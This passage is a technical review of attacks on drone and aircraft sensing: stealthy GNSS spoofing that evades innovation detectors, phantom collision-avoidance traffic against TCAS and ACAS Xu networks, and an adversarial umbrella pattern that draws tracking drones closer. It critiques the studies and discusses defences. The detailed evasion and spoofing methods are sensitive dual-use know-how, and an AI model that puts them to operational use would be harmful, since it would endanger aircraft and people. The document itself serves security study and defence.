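The attacker has white-box access, meaning they know the navigation algorithm and its parameters. Knowing the algorithm is plausible because many drones run PX4 or its open-source rival ArduPilot, but an owner may have changed the parameters. The attacker must also track the drone's position and velocity in flight, for example from a second drone alongside. They can change only the position and velocity that the satellite receiver reports, not the inertial sensors' readings. Wang and colleagues say that the attack needs no prior knowledge of the detector. However, they chose the attack's settings by watching how high the chi-squared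 statistic rose, so they were acting as an adaptive attacker against at least that test.

The trigger comes from an experiment on how a drone's motion affects the filter. The researchers applied equal false signals in straight flight and in circular flight at the same speed. In circular flight, the position error changed more and a false velocity raised the test statistic less. They attribute this to the filter's straight-line approximations, which fit a turning drone badly, and to noise settings fixed before the flight. SSD therefore falsifies position while the drone flies straight and velocity while it manoeuvres. When the researchers swapped the two, the chi-squared detector caught the attack after nine seconds.

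They tested SSD on PX4's filter and a variant of it along three simulated paths, and reported no flight test. The table gives the errors in the PX4 filter's position estimates.

| Path | Duration | Average error, normal | Average error, attacked | Final error, normal | Final error, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 20 s | 0.95 m | 5.68 m | 1.80 m | 5.89 m |
| Spiral | 48 s | 1.31 m | 4.09 m | 1.78 m | 6.15 m |
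| U-shaped | 71 s | 1.46 m | 5.38 m | 0.95 m | 10.47 m |

The variant filter performed about as badly, with average errors of 4.0 to 6.4 metres under attack. Errors of this size could make a drone hit a wall during an inspection, but would hardly matter over an open field. The paper's table shows that the average and final errors rose to about 4.3 and 5.9 times their normal values. These are increases of roughly 326% and 492%, not the 425% and 591% stated in the paper. The straight path had a larger average error than the spiral, which does not fit well with the paper's claim that drones are more vulnerable when manoeuvring.

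SSD stayed below the chi-squared detector's threshold of 11.1, which corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate for the five quantities the receiver reports. With one reading a second, that is again about three false alarms a minute. A usable drone would need a higher threshold, which would be easier to stay below, so the result is fairly strong. The comparison with earlier attacks is weaker because it covers only two simple ones, which add a random offset to the position or multiply it by a constant. The detector caught both. The researchers did not compare SSD with the optimised stealthy attacks that they criticise for needing too much computation.

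The other two detectors compare a drone's sensor readings with a model of how it should respond to its controls. The older one (Choi and colleagues, 2018) uses a linear model and never raised an alarm. The newer one, SAVIOR (Quinonez and colleagues, 2020), uses a nonlinear model and adds up the differences over time. Under SSD, SAVIOR's statistic peaked at 19.69 on the straight path, just below the alarm threshold of about 20, and stayed well below the threshold on the U-shaped path. On the spiral, SAVIOR detected the attack after 31 seconds. Wang and colleagues emphasise this delay, since SAVIOR had needed about 0.3 seconds in earlier work. They list its success rate on the spiral as 35.4%, which matches the 17 seconds that remained out of 48, so the figure appears to be a share of the flight time and not of the attacks. They give no false-alarm rate for either detector.

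Wang and colleagues acknowledge two practical limits. An attacker who follows the drone with a standard vision tracker has a more than 73% chance of losing it within 60 seconds, which is shorter than the U-shaped flight. A sustained attack also requires a lot of energy from the attacker. As a defence, they propose adjusting *Q* and *R* in flight, which seems reasonable. But they suggest that a larger *Q* and a smaller *R* would make the filter less sensitive to attack, and this looks backwards. In their own equation, both changes increase the gain *K*, so each false reading would move the estimate further.

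### Adding up the small errors

*Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) notes that slow drifts can escape innovation tests for a long time. A single-sample test evaluates each reading separately, so it ignores evidence that builds up across readings. Fifty innovations in a row that point slightly too far north are very unlikely to be noise, even though each reading is unremarkable.

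The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total. In the version that Murguia and Ruths analyse, the total after reading *k* is

*C*ₖ = max(0, *C*ₖ₋₁ + *q*ₖ − *b*),

and the detector raises an alarm and starts again from zero when *C*ₖ exceeds a threshold *τ*. The constant *b* must be larger than the number of quantities measured, which is the average of *q* in normal flight. Otherwise the total climbs on noise alone and an alarm is inevitable. With a suitable *b*, the total keeps falling back to zero in normal flight and climbs when the innovations are persistently too large.

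For the drone with two axes and a 2-metre standard deviation, setting *b* to 3 and *τ* to about 25 gives roughly one false alarm an hour at five tests a second. A single-sample test has the same rate with a threshold of 19.6. The table compares the calculated average delays when a spoofer shifts the innovation on one axis by a steady amount, again assuming independent samples.

| Steady shift in the innovation | Single-sample test | CUSUM |
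|---|---|---|
| 4 m | about 17 s | about 2 s |
| 3 m | about 65 s | about 4 s |
| 2 m | about 5 min | about 20 s |

CUSUM is much faster in every row, but it may take many minutes to raise an alarm for a shift below 2 metres. Such a shift adds less to each *q* than *b* takes away, so the total tends to fall. The designer can lower *b* to 2.5 to catch smaller shifts, but must then raise *τ* to about 37 to keep the same false-alarm rate, which slows the response to large errors. Signals that bounce off a building can also shift the position in the same direction for many seconds, and CUSUM cannot distinguish these harmless errors from spoofing. A drone flying between tall buildings would therefore have more false alarms than the calculation predicts.

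Against an adaptive attacker, CUSUM reduces the damage without stopping it. Murguia and Ruths consider a worst case in which the attacker knows the filter, the true sensor readings and even the current value of the running total. Such an attacker can cancel the noise and hold *q* just below the alarm level, which they call a zero-alarm attack. A single-sample test with threshold *α* lets the attacker hold *q* at *α* indefinitely, while CUSUM allows only *b* after the first step. The bounds on the resulting estimation error differ by a factor of √(*α*/*b*). With *α* at 9.21 and *b* close to 2, CUSUM more than halves the bound. The single-sample test could match it only with a false-alarm rate of about 37%. (Murguia and Ruths print 63%, which is the share of normal readings that would pass.)

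Murguia and Ruths tested their formulas on a simulated chemical reactor. Their bounds hold for systems in which an error fades if left alone, as a reactor's temperature tends to settle. An error in a drone's inertial position does not shrink on its own. On a drone, CUSUM therefore limits how fast the estimate can drift, but the total error can grow for as long as the attack lasts.

An attacker could also trigger a few alarms without being noticed. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) describes "hidden" attacks, which raise alarms exactly as often as normal noise does. Unless the system has another means of detection, these attacks can cause arbitrarily large errors, because matching the normal alarm rate doesn't limit the size of the error behind each alarm. An operator who only counts alarms would miss this, so the detector should also record how far each error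 exceeded the threshold.

### Tests on simulated drones

In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, Park and Yoo (2026) ran the real ArduPilot software on eight simulated drones and shifted all eight satellite-derived positions together by 20 centimetres a second. The drones drifted about 10 metres off course, and the autopilots' built-in checks raised no alarms in 20 runs.

The innovations still contained enough evidence to detect the attack. Park and Yoo smoothed the recorded innovations after the flights and set a threshold on the peak. This monitor detected the attack in 20 out of 20 runs at each of four drift speeds, from 2 to 20 centimetres a second. In a separate test of slower drifts, it detected 10 out of 10 at 1 centimetre a second but only 1 out of 10 at 0.5 centimetres a second.

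The monitor's false-alarm rate is much less certain. It raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack, against a target of 5%. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it were 10% for each 90-second run, an hour of flying without an attack would produce about four false alarms, which is probably too many for a drone that lands or returns home at every alarm.

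Drones in a swarm can also measure the distances between themselves by radio and compare these with their satellite positions. This can reveal a spoofer that misleads only some of the drones, but not one that shifts all the positions by the same amount, because the distances still match. Park and Yoo tested two detectors of this kind and found them little better than guessing. A full version of one caught 1 of 60 attacks, fewer than its 5% false-alarm rate would produce by chance. A perfectly uniform shift is an idealisation, though. They cite a formal analysis in which one transmitter can preserve the exact formation of at most nine drones, and a larger swarm would need several coordinated transmitters.

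To detect a common shift, the swarm needs at least one position reference that does not depend on satellites, which Park and Yoo call an anchor. A camera that recognises landmarks at known locations would do. But an anchor can also drift slowly, and the detector has to tolerate this. Suppose it drifts by *γ* centimetres a second over a flight of length *T*, and an attack of speed *v* begins at time *t* in the same direction. The detector's threshold must be at least *γT* to avoid false alarms. By the end of the flight, the gap between the satellite position and the anchor is *v*(*T* − *t*) − *γT*. The detector therefore raises an alarm only if

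*v* > 2*γ* / (1 − *t*/*T*).

If the attack starts a quarter of the way through, the limit is 2.67*γ*. In simulation, Park and Yoo measured 2.66*γ* plus 1.3 centimetres a second, and attributed the difference to sensor noise. With an anchor that drifts 1 centimetre a second, an attacker could stay undetected at just under 4 centimetres a second, which adds up to about 2.4 metres over the last 60 seconds of an 80-second flight.

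This limit applies to a detector that uses only the current size of the gap. A drifting anchor could completely hide the attack from such a detector, whereas CUSUM and a related test, the generalised likelihood ratio, still detected when the drift changed speed. Neither test can detect an attack that starts at the same time as the anchor's drift and has the same shape, because there is then no change to find.

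Park and Yoo also tested an adaptive attacker who starts very slowly and speeds up later, which raised the average time to detection from 5.9 to 33.4 seconds. They cut the undetected displacement from 4.80 to 0.36 metres by learning the anchor's normal drift during a period known to be free of attacks and then subtracting it. A drone that takes off inside a spoofed area won't have such a period to learn from.

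Other groups have added machine learning to the detector. *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025) presents a neural network that takes as input the sequence of differences between a physical model's predictions and the sensor readings. In most of the tests, it beat the other methods, including a standard classifier with the same input, whose F1 score was roughly 0.72 to 0.85 depending on the conditions. The F1 score balances missed attacks against false alarms, but it depends on how many attacks the test data contain, so it gives little idea of how often the detector would interrupt a normal flight.

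Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, monitor a drone's decisions instead of its position. Their drone uses reinforcement learning to keep clear of other aircraft, and its network gives each possible action a Q-value, an estimate of the future reward. A slow drift changes these values, and they use a Bayesian test to find when the pattern changed. They report that this detects drifts that conventional detectors miss. The method is promising for aircraft that already have such a network, but an attacker with white-box access could calculate the same Q-values and try to keep them steady.

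### What the drone can do after an alarm

After an alarm, the drone must keep flying without a reliable position. Most recovery methods switch from the normal controller to a backup that steers for safety. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Optimal Probabilistic Recovery. In the paper's example, false satellite signals make a drone calculate that it is too high, so it begins to descend. The detector flags a mismatch between the reported altitude and the control commands. The backup then replaces the satellite altitude with a "virtual sensor", a prediction from the drone's physical model, and makes the drone climb back to a safe height.

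In simulations, the method returned the drone to the target zone faster and more often than two earlier methods. It did slightly better when the system could identify the one corrupted sensor and keep using the rest. However, a virtual sensor needs a correct starting point. After a sudden attack, the drone can use its last position from before the jump, but after a slow drift, the position estimate may already be several metres wrong when the alarm sounds, and the virtual sensor will start with the same error.

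The method also needs someone to define the safe zones before the flight, and a zone may no longer be safe when the drone gets there. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues propose letting a language model with access to the camera choose a landing place, such as an empty roof rather than a crowded one. They acknowledge that the model could pick somewhere dangerous or out of reach, and plan a separate verifier to check its choices. They leave the evaluation of this proposal to future work.

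A swarm with anchors can recover its true positions instead of retreating. Park and Yoo first use the measured distances to reconstruct the swarm's shape. They then fit this shape to the positions of the drones that have anchors, trying every group of three and keeping the fit that matches the most anchors. With four anchors among eight drones, the median position error for the other four was 0.39 metres, despite 10.1 metres of satellite drift. When a quarter of the anchors gave false positions, the error was 0.31 metres in a separate set of runs. When half did, it rose to 2.27 metres because the accurate anchors were no longer a majority.

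These results also depend on having at least three honest anchors that are not in a straight line, and distance measurements that the attacker cannot forge. The simulated camera was accurate to about 6 centimetres, but only within about 4 metres of the centre of its landmarks. All the tests were simulations, with no radio transmissions or physical drones.

A drone could also learn to keep flying safely during an attack without waiting for an alarm. *ARMOR* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a controller to withstand physical attacks on its sensors. Under GPS spoofing, an ordinary learned controller left its path and crashed, while ARMOR stayed close to the path and finished the mission. Across five types of attack, ARMOR completed 88% of its missions on average and never crashed. This is the most encouraging result for learned flight control in these studies, but because the types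 of attack were fixed, it is weak evidence of how ARMOR would perform against an attacker who designs false signals specifically to defeat it.

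## False traffic reports and a neural collision-avoidance system

Satellite spoofing gives an aircraft a false reading of its own position. An attacker can also report a second aircraft that does not exist, and the collision-avoidance system may then order a manoeuvre to avoid it. Researchers have triggered such manoeuvres in the conventional system that airliners carry. Others have trained neural networks to do a similar job on drones and have proved mathematically how those networks behave. Nobody appears to have tested such an attack on these networks, but the radio attacks limit how useful the proofs are.

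### What airliners carry, and what the networks would replace

Airliners use TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. *On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. TCAS sends a radio query to each nearby aircraft, whose transponder replies after a fixed delay *d*. If the reply arrives a time Δ*T* after the query, the distance is *R* = *c*(Δ*T* − *d*)/2, where *c* is the speed of light. The reply contains the other aircraft's altitude, and a direction-finding antenna gives a rough bearing. TCAS compares these values with written thresholds, and no part of it is learned. It first issues a traffic advisory, which tells the crew to look out for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an order to climb or descend. Pilots must obey it, and some newer airliners carry it out automatically.

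The planned successor is a family of systems called ACAS X. The version for drones, ACAS Xu, can order turns. Its designers calculated a score for every manoeuvre in millions of possible situations and stored the scores in a table. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, according to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Even a version 180 times smaller needs over 2 gigabytes, which is too large for older certified avionics, where it would need to be under about 120 megabytes. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, which cut the storage by a factor of 1,000.

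These networks are research versions. ACAS Xu was developed around the table, and the networks were only a candidate to replace that table. *MUC-G4*, a 2025 paper on checking compressed networks, still used them as a benchmark. Longo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that ACAS X was not yet operational and that they expected it to enter operation in the 2030s.

A network could copy the table's scores closely and still give different advice, because in many situations the two best manoeuvres have almost equal scores and a small error can reverse their order. A network trained with the usual squared error matched the table on only 72–74% of turn advisories. Julian and colleagues then increased the penalty for underrating the best manoeuvre or overrating the others, which raised agreement to 90–94%. Despite the remaining differences, this network did better than the table on most measures of safety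 and efficiency in simulated encounters.

### Forty-five networks and ten properties

Seven variables describe an encounter. To make the calculation faster, the researchers trained a separate network for each combination of values of two of them, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory. Nine time values and five advisories give 45 networks. Each has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. According to *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a method for verifying the networks, each has six hidden layers of 50 units. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees a second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees a second. All 45 networks fit in under 3 megabytes.

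Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network gives an output for every point in a continuous space, so any finite set of tests leaves gaps. Reluplex takes a property, such as "the network never gives a certain advisory when the intruder is in a certain position", and searches for an input that violates it. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for the whole region.

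Each hidden unit has two modes: it passes on a positive number unchanged or turns a negative one into zero. If every unit's mode were known, the network would reduce to linear equations, which are easy to solve, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes. Reluplex starts without choosing the modes, repairs any unit whose output does not match its input, and splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same unit five times. It also narrows the possible range of each unit as it goes. The researchers found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

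| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit (lower is better) | 45 | Held on 41, timed out on 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Held on all |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held |
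| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Failed |
| Three other checks for consistent advice | 1 each | Held |

The researchers later judged the 35 failures acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. The proofs also have a small gap, because Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed. The researchers monitored the rounding errors but acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result.

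### An encounter with an aircraft that isn't there

Suppose a drone flies with these networks, and its sensors report an intruder directly ahead, inside the region that one of the proofs covers. The network cannot output "clear of conflict" there, so it outputs a turn, say a strong right, which takes the drone through 60 degrees in 20 seconds. This would be good advice if the intruder existed, but the report came from an attacker's transmitter, and the turn takes the drone towards a radio mast. The advice is harmful even though the network has satisfied every proven property.

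The proof helps the attacker because it guarantees that a phantom directly ahead will make any of the 42 networks react, so the attacker needs no access to their weights. The original table would also react to the phantom. Removing this behaviour would be worse, because the drone would fail to react to real aircraft in its path.

ACAS Xu allows for imperfect sensors. A Kalman filter produces several possible states *s*ᵢ with weights *b*ᵢ, and the system chooses the manoeuvre *a* with the best weighted score, Σ *b*ᵢ*Q*(*s*ᵢ, *a*). This works well for random noise around a real aircraft's position, but with a phantom, all the possible states are grouped around the same false position.

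A proof about a network's outputs for given inputs doesn't establish whether the inputs are true, but it can make an attack harder. If the network provably gives the same advice throughout a region of inputs, an attacker can't change that advice by slightly shifting the reported distance within the region. The attacker has to report an aircraft that doesn't exist or shift a real one's reported position a long way. Engineers could also extend the proof to include the sensors, but they would have to assume what an attacker can do to the sensors, and the proof would be only as reliable as that assumption.

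Where the phantom can appear also depends on how the drone detects traffic. If the system measures bearing from the radio signal, the phantom appears in the direction of the transmitter, so the attacker would have to be ahead of the drone. ADS-B, the position broadcast described earlier, removes this restriction. Its messages are neither encrypted nor authenticated, so an attacker could place a phantom in any position if the drone trusted them.

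### Attacking a certified TCAS unit

TCAS is harder to deceive than ADS-B because it measures the distance to other aircraft itself. Longo and colleagues say earlier attempts on real equipment failed because the attackers' radios replied too slowly, which would have made the phantom aircraft appear far away. The researchers' system replies sooner than a genuine transponder, so the phantom appears closer than the transmitter. An attacker needs the public standard, about $10,000 of commercial equipment and considerable skill, but no access to the aircraft.

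Researchers tested the attack on a certified TCAS unit with simulated flight data, keeping the antennas in a shielded enclosure. In 200 runs with a phantom aircraft placed very close to the target, traffic advisories appeared within 10 seconds and resolution advisories within 20. The attacker could make the unit order a descent by placing the phantom above the target, or a climb by placing it below. A second attack, which worked every time, impersonated a ground station and switched off resolution advisories.

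The first attack works from up to 4.2 kilometres away. Longo and colleagues calculate that an airliner at 950 km/h covers that distance in 16 seconds, which gives the attacker about an 80% chance of causing a resolution advisory. However, airliners reach that speed at cruising altitude, around 11 kilometres up, where a transmitter on the ground would be out of range. Aircraft near airports are more exposed. At 250 km/h, an aircraft takes a minute to cover 4.2 kilometres, three times as long as the slowest advisory took in the tests. TCAS gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, so the attack cannot cause one in the final moments before landing.

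The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released an advisory about both flaws, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (2025), on 21 January. CISA rates the severity of the phantom attack at 6.0 out of 10 and the second attack at 7.1. It says both require very specific conditions and are "unlikely to be exploited outside of a lab setting". It offers no mitigation for phantoms. Operators can fix the second flaw by installing a transponder that meets a newer standard or by upgrading to ACAS X, but ACAS X is not yet in service.

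CISA's judgement is reasonable for the phantom attack. No other devices were using the frequency during the tests, but a real attacker would have to pick out one aircraft's signals in busy airspace, know its position precisely and transmit with enough power. CISA's judgement is less convincing for the second attack. CISA describes both flaws as highly complex to exploit, but it rates the complexity of the second as low in the advisory's detailed scoring, and Longo and colleagues say someone with limited expertise could carry out the attack.

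### False alerts over Washington

On 1 March 2025, less than six weeks after the advisory, crews approaching Reagan Washington National Airport received collision alerts for about three hours. In *Unknown Target*, Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the events from radio recordings and ADS-B data. Ten aircraft received alerts, eight of them resolution advisories, and three abandoned their landings. The reported intruder stayed at about 2,300 feet and was typically 370 metres away, but no pilot saw it and controllers had no radar return.

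The reported distances do not fit a stationary object, and a real aircraft following each flight would probably have been visible. The researchers conclude that a transmitter on the ground was sending signals that made it appear closer than it was, and they describe the evidence for a cyberattack as compelling. In a laboratory, they made replies appear to come from a point 1.9 kilometres closer than their transmitter. They measured this with test equipment, not a TCAS unit, so the result supports their explanation but does not reproduce the incident.

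According to a letter from House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025), the FAA traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system operating outside agreed limits. Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing that the Navy and the Secret Service had been testing counter-drone technology in the band TCAS uses, and the FAA's acting head confirmed his account (DroneXL, 2025). The Secret Service denied testing anything in the area that day, according to FLYING Magazine.

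A counter-drone system is therefore the most likely source, and there is no public evidence that anyone meant to create phantom aircraft. The incident still weakens CISA's case, because equipment outside a laboratory repeatedly caused false orders on airliners in service. It provides less evidence that an attacker could target a particular aircraft and control what its crew sees. Longo and colleagues say CISA is updating its advisory.

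### Detecting a phantom

An aircraft could check whether the direction of a signal matches the altitude reported in it. Suppose an airliner is 1,000 metres above the ground and receives a reply indicating another aircraft 300 metres higher and 1 kilometre away. A genuine reply would arrive from about 17 degrees above the horizontal, while one sent from the ground 2 kilometres away would arrive from about 27 degrees below it. Even a crude measurement would reveal the difference. With this check, an attacker would have to transmit from above the aircraft to cause a false descent, which rules out almost every attack from the ground.

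A receiver can check closing speed using the Doppler effect, which raises the frequency of a signal from an approaching source. A phantom aircraft's signal would have the wrong frequency if the phantom appeared to approach faster than the transmitter. But a closing speed of 100 metres a second changes the frequency by only one part in three million, and a genuine transmitter's frequency can be off by more than that. Longo and colleagues consider the angle and Doppler checks the most practical defences because each airline could install them independently. They did not test either check, so neither has a measured detection or false-alarm rate.

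Signal strength is easier to measure but also easier to fake. If a transmitter 2 kilometres away claims to be at 370 metres, its signal should be about 29 times weaker than that of a real aircraft of equal power at 370 metres, but the attacker can transmit more strongly to compensate. Checking signal strength is more useful when several aircraft receive the same signal at different distances, because one power setting is unlikely to produce the expected strength at all of them. Ghazanfari and colleagues also list cameras and tests of whether a reported path is physically possible. Cameras would help by day in clear weather, but a carefully planned phantom could easily follow a plausible path.

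Several ground receivers can locate a transmitter by comparing when its signal arrives, without relying on the contents of its message. If the signal reaches one receiver a microsecond before another, the transmitter is about 300 metres closer to the first. Each pair of receivers narrows the possible positions to a curve, and the curves cross at the source. Longo and colleagues cite a related method by Strohmeier and colleagues that located ground-based ADS-B spoofers to within about 145 metres. That is accurate enough to expose most false aircraft, but only where receivers are installed and calibrated. An attacker with a directional antenna may also be able to keep the signal away from the receivers.

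*Unknown Target* proposes a method that needs no new receivers. When TCAS issues a resolution advisory against an aircraft with an older type of transponder, it broadcasts the intruder's range and bearing. The range may be false, but the bearing should still point roughly towards the transmitter. The method combines these reports as follows:

1. It converts each bearing to a compass direction and discards those that disagree with most of the others.
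2. It scatters 1,000 guesses for the transmitter's position around the first report, and allows for the largest range error an attacker could cause.
3. For each new report, it multiplies a guess's weight by two likelihoods, one for bearing and one for range. A bearing error *δ* of up to 6 degrees costs nothing. Between 6 and 27 degrees the likelihood is exp(−½(*δ*/9)²), so a guess that is 18 degrees off keeps about 14% of its weight. Larger errors leave almost none.
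4. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it draws a new set around them, moves each one slightly and continues.

In 300,000 simulations, the median error was 332, 855 or 1,205 metres, depending on how much the attacker could falsify the range. The calculation took 7.4 seconds on average. The method assumes one stationary transmitter, and its confidence region grows when that assumption is wrong. With moving transmitters, the region's median area grew from 5 to 155 square kilometres, so an investigator could at least see that the estimate was unreliable.

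For the Washington incident, two aircraft were enough to narrow the search for the transmitter to about 4.3 square kilometres within 40 minutes of the first alert. This area is a 33% confidence region, so by the method's own estimate the transmitter was more likely to be outside it. The method also cannot prevent the first false orders. Newer transponder signals don't trigger a broadcast of range and bearing, so for these the method would need pilots to report the values by radio.

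### Why the radio standard changes slowly

Cryptographic authentication would let receivers reject messages from unknown transmitters, but an airliner with a spoofed GPS receiver would still send a false position with a valid signature. TCAS would also need to authenticate the replies it uses to measure distance. Researchers have designed distance-bounding protocols for this, in which a device must answer an unpredictable challenge within a strict time limit.

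The main obstacle to signing replies is compatibility. The TCAS standard requires a unit to accept any correctly addressed message, and nearly every commercial aircraft has to carry the system. If only some aircraft signed their replies, an attacker could pose as an older aircraft that didn't. Rejecting all unsigned replies would stop this, but TCAS would then ignore real aircraft that hadn't yet been upgraded. Its designers are unlikely to accept that risk because they prefer false alarms to missed collisions.

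The manufacturers that Longo and colleagues contacted acknowledged the attack but saw no need to act themselves, because it affects any equipment that follows the standard. Standards bodies are discussing a compatible change to transponder messages that would add room for authentication data. ACAS X will have to work with TCAS, which Longo and colleagues expect to remain in use for decades.

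## FlyTrap: a printed umbrella that draws tracking drones closer

An attacker can deceive a drone's camera without transmitting anything. *FlyTrap* (2025), by Xie, Fakih and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, describes a printed umbrella that draws a drone towards the person it is following. The person opens the umbrella and points it at the drone. The drone's neural network mistakes part of the pattern for the same person farther away, and the drone flies closer to restore its usual distance. Once it is close enough, the person can catch it with a net gun or knock it out of the air.

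The group presented the work at a security conference in San Diego in February 2026. US police already use tracking drones to follow people, and criminals use them for stalking. The person under the umbrella could therefore be a suspect avoiding the police or a victim getting rid of a stalker's drone, as Bell (2026) notes in *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones*.

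### How a tracking drone keeps its distance

When the operator draws a box round a person, the tracker saves the image inside it as a template. In each later frame it proposes several boxes that might contain the same person, gives each a confidence score and reports the highest-scoring one. If that score is high enough, the drone turns, moves sideways or changes height to keep the box in the centre of the picture, and flies forwards or backwards to keep the box at its original size.

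The drone therefore judges distance from the size of the box. In a simple camera model, an object of height *s* at distance *d* appears *p* = *f·s*/*d* pixels tall, where *f* is the focal length. Suppose a drone is following a person at 10 metres, where the person appears 100 pixels tall, and the tracker starts to report boxes at half the true height. The drone receives a height of 50 pixels, which would be right for a person 20 metres away, so it flies forward. At 5 metres the person appears 200 pixels tall, the tracker reports 100, and the drone settles there. In general, if the tracker reports a fraction *r* of the true height, the drone moves from its original distance *d*₀ to *r·d*₀.

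The fraction has to refer to height or width. A box with half the area has about 71% of the height, which would bring the drone only as close as 7.1 metres. Xie and colleagues measure shrinkage by area in their tests but by length in their proof, so they overstate the effect when they say that halving the area halves the distance.

The false box also sits on the umbrella, which is usually smaller than the person. If *λ* is the umbrella's size divided by the person's height, and *r* is now the box's height divided by the umbrella's, the drone settles at a distance of *λ·r·d*₀. For a person 1.7 metres tall with an umbrella 1.2 metres across, *λ* is about 0.7. A box half as tall as the umbrella would then bring the drone from 10 metres away to about 3.5 metres.

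A pattern that always shrinks the box to the same share of the umbrella stops the drone at one distance. To bring the drone from 10 metres to half a metre, *λ·r* has to fall to 0.05, and a tracker is unlikely to accept such a small target from 10 metres away. The researchers' main design is therefore progressive. It contains smaller and smaller structures that the camera resolves as the drone approaches, which keep shrinking the box and drawing the drone closer.

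### Between evasion and spoofing

FlyTrap is an evasion attack, because a flawless model would not mistake part of an umbrella for a person farther away, but its effect on the drone is much closer to sensor spoofing. The controller treats the tracker's box as a distance reading, and the pattern makes that reading false but plausible, much as a forged satellite signal gives a navigation filter a false position. Defences against either kind of attack could therefore help, such as a tracker that ignores the pattern or a second distance measurement that contradicts the false reading.

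The researchers also tried a cruder umbrella that is even closer to spoofing. It carries a small photograph of the person holding it, which from the air could look like the same person farther away. Even a very good tracker might accept the photograph as its target.

Earlier physical attacks on trackers used television screens, sheets of printed paper and projectors. None of these suits someone a drone is following outdoors. A television is awkward to carry, paper is barely visible from the air, and a projector needs a flat surface nearby and the right light. These attacks also disrupted only the tracking, and an operator can reselect a lost target. DoubleStar, another attack, projects light at the paired cameras that some drones use to avoid obstacles, but Xie and colleagues put its range at about 6 metres. They suggest using FlyTrap to bring a drone within range of such attacks.

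### White-box tests on video and on the ground

Xie and colleagues designed their patterns with full knowledge of four published trackers. One, MixFormer, uses a transformer, a newer kind of network that needs more computation. The other three are versions of SiamRPN, an older, faster convolutional design.

In the first tests, the researchers digitally added the patterns to umbrellas in recorded video. A frame counted as a success if the false box was small enough, had a high enough confidence score and lay entirely on the umbrella. They repeated the count with strict and lenient limits and averaged the results. The progressive pattern scored 53.6% across the four trackers, compared with 33.9% for a simpler pattern and 36.0% for the photograph. On the AlexNet version of SiamRPN, however, the photograph scored slightly higher than the progressive pattern, at 37.2% compared with 35.6%.

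The progressive pattern's advantage over the photograph was larger when the researchers changed the scene. With a new location, the pattern scored 61.8% and the photograph 27.3%. With a new person, the scores were 56.6% and 15.0%, and with both new, 34.0% and 12.6%. An attacker could therefore print one umbrella and use it in places the designer had never filmed. Oddly, the pattern did better in new locations than in those used to design it. The test videos probably differ in difficulty, and the dataset includes only four people.

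The paper's reported 100% success rate comes from its physical tests. The researchers built a drone with its own camera, computer and tracking software, but they did not fly it, for safety and ease of measurement. Instead, an operator carried it towards the umbrella until the tracker's reported box had grown back to its original size. This is a fair test of the tracker and the geometry, but it leaves out the effects of flight, including vibration, braking and the tilt of an accelerating drone.

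The researchers started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and set three target distances: 9 metres for a net gun, 6 metres for DoubleStar and half a metre for a crash. Every pattern drew the drone to within 9 metres every time, but this means little because several of the starting points were already that close. The 6-metre results have the same weakness to a lesser extent. Only one combination fell short of that target, succeeding six times out of seven.

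The half-metre goal is much more informative. All four simpler patterns failed every time, while the progressive patterns, which the researchers printed for MixFormer and one version of SiamRPN, succeeded every time. This is strong evidence that the progressive design matters, but weaker evidence for a 100% success rate, since seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true rate as low as about 59%. The researchers also used the same location and person as in their training videos.

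### Three commercial drones

Xie and colleagues took the umbrellas they had made for the published trackers to a sports field and pointed them at three commercial drones, a DJI Mini 4 Pro, a DJI Neo and a HoverAir X1, without any knowledge of the software inside. An attacker who wanted white-box access to a commercial tracker could buy the drone and reverse engineer it, but the researchers did not do this.

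Patterns made for one tracker rarely work on another, so the attack could easily have failed. In the video tests, when the researchers switched trackers, the simpler patterns scored 13.1% on average and the progressive ones only 4.0%. The simple MixFormer pattern did best, at 18.2%. It contains a shape like a standing person, which many trackers might respond to, whereas the progressive patterns depend on quirks of one network.

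The simple MixFormer pattern was also the only one that worked on the commercial drones, and it worked on all three. The table shows how many of each drone's ten flights brought it within each distance.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 6 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 8 |

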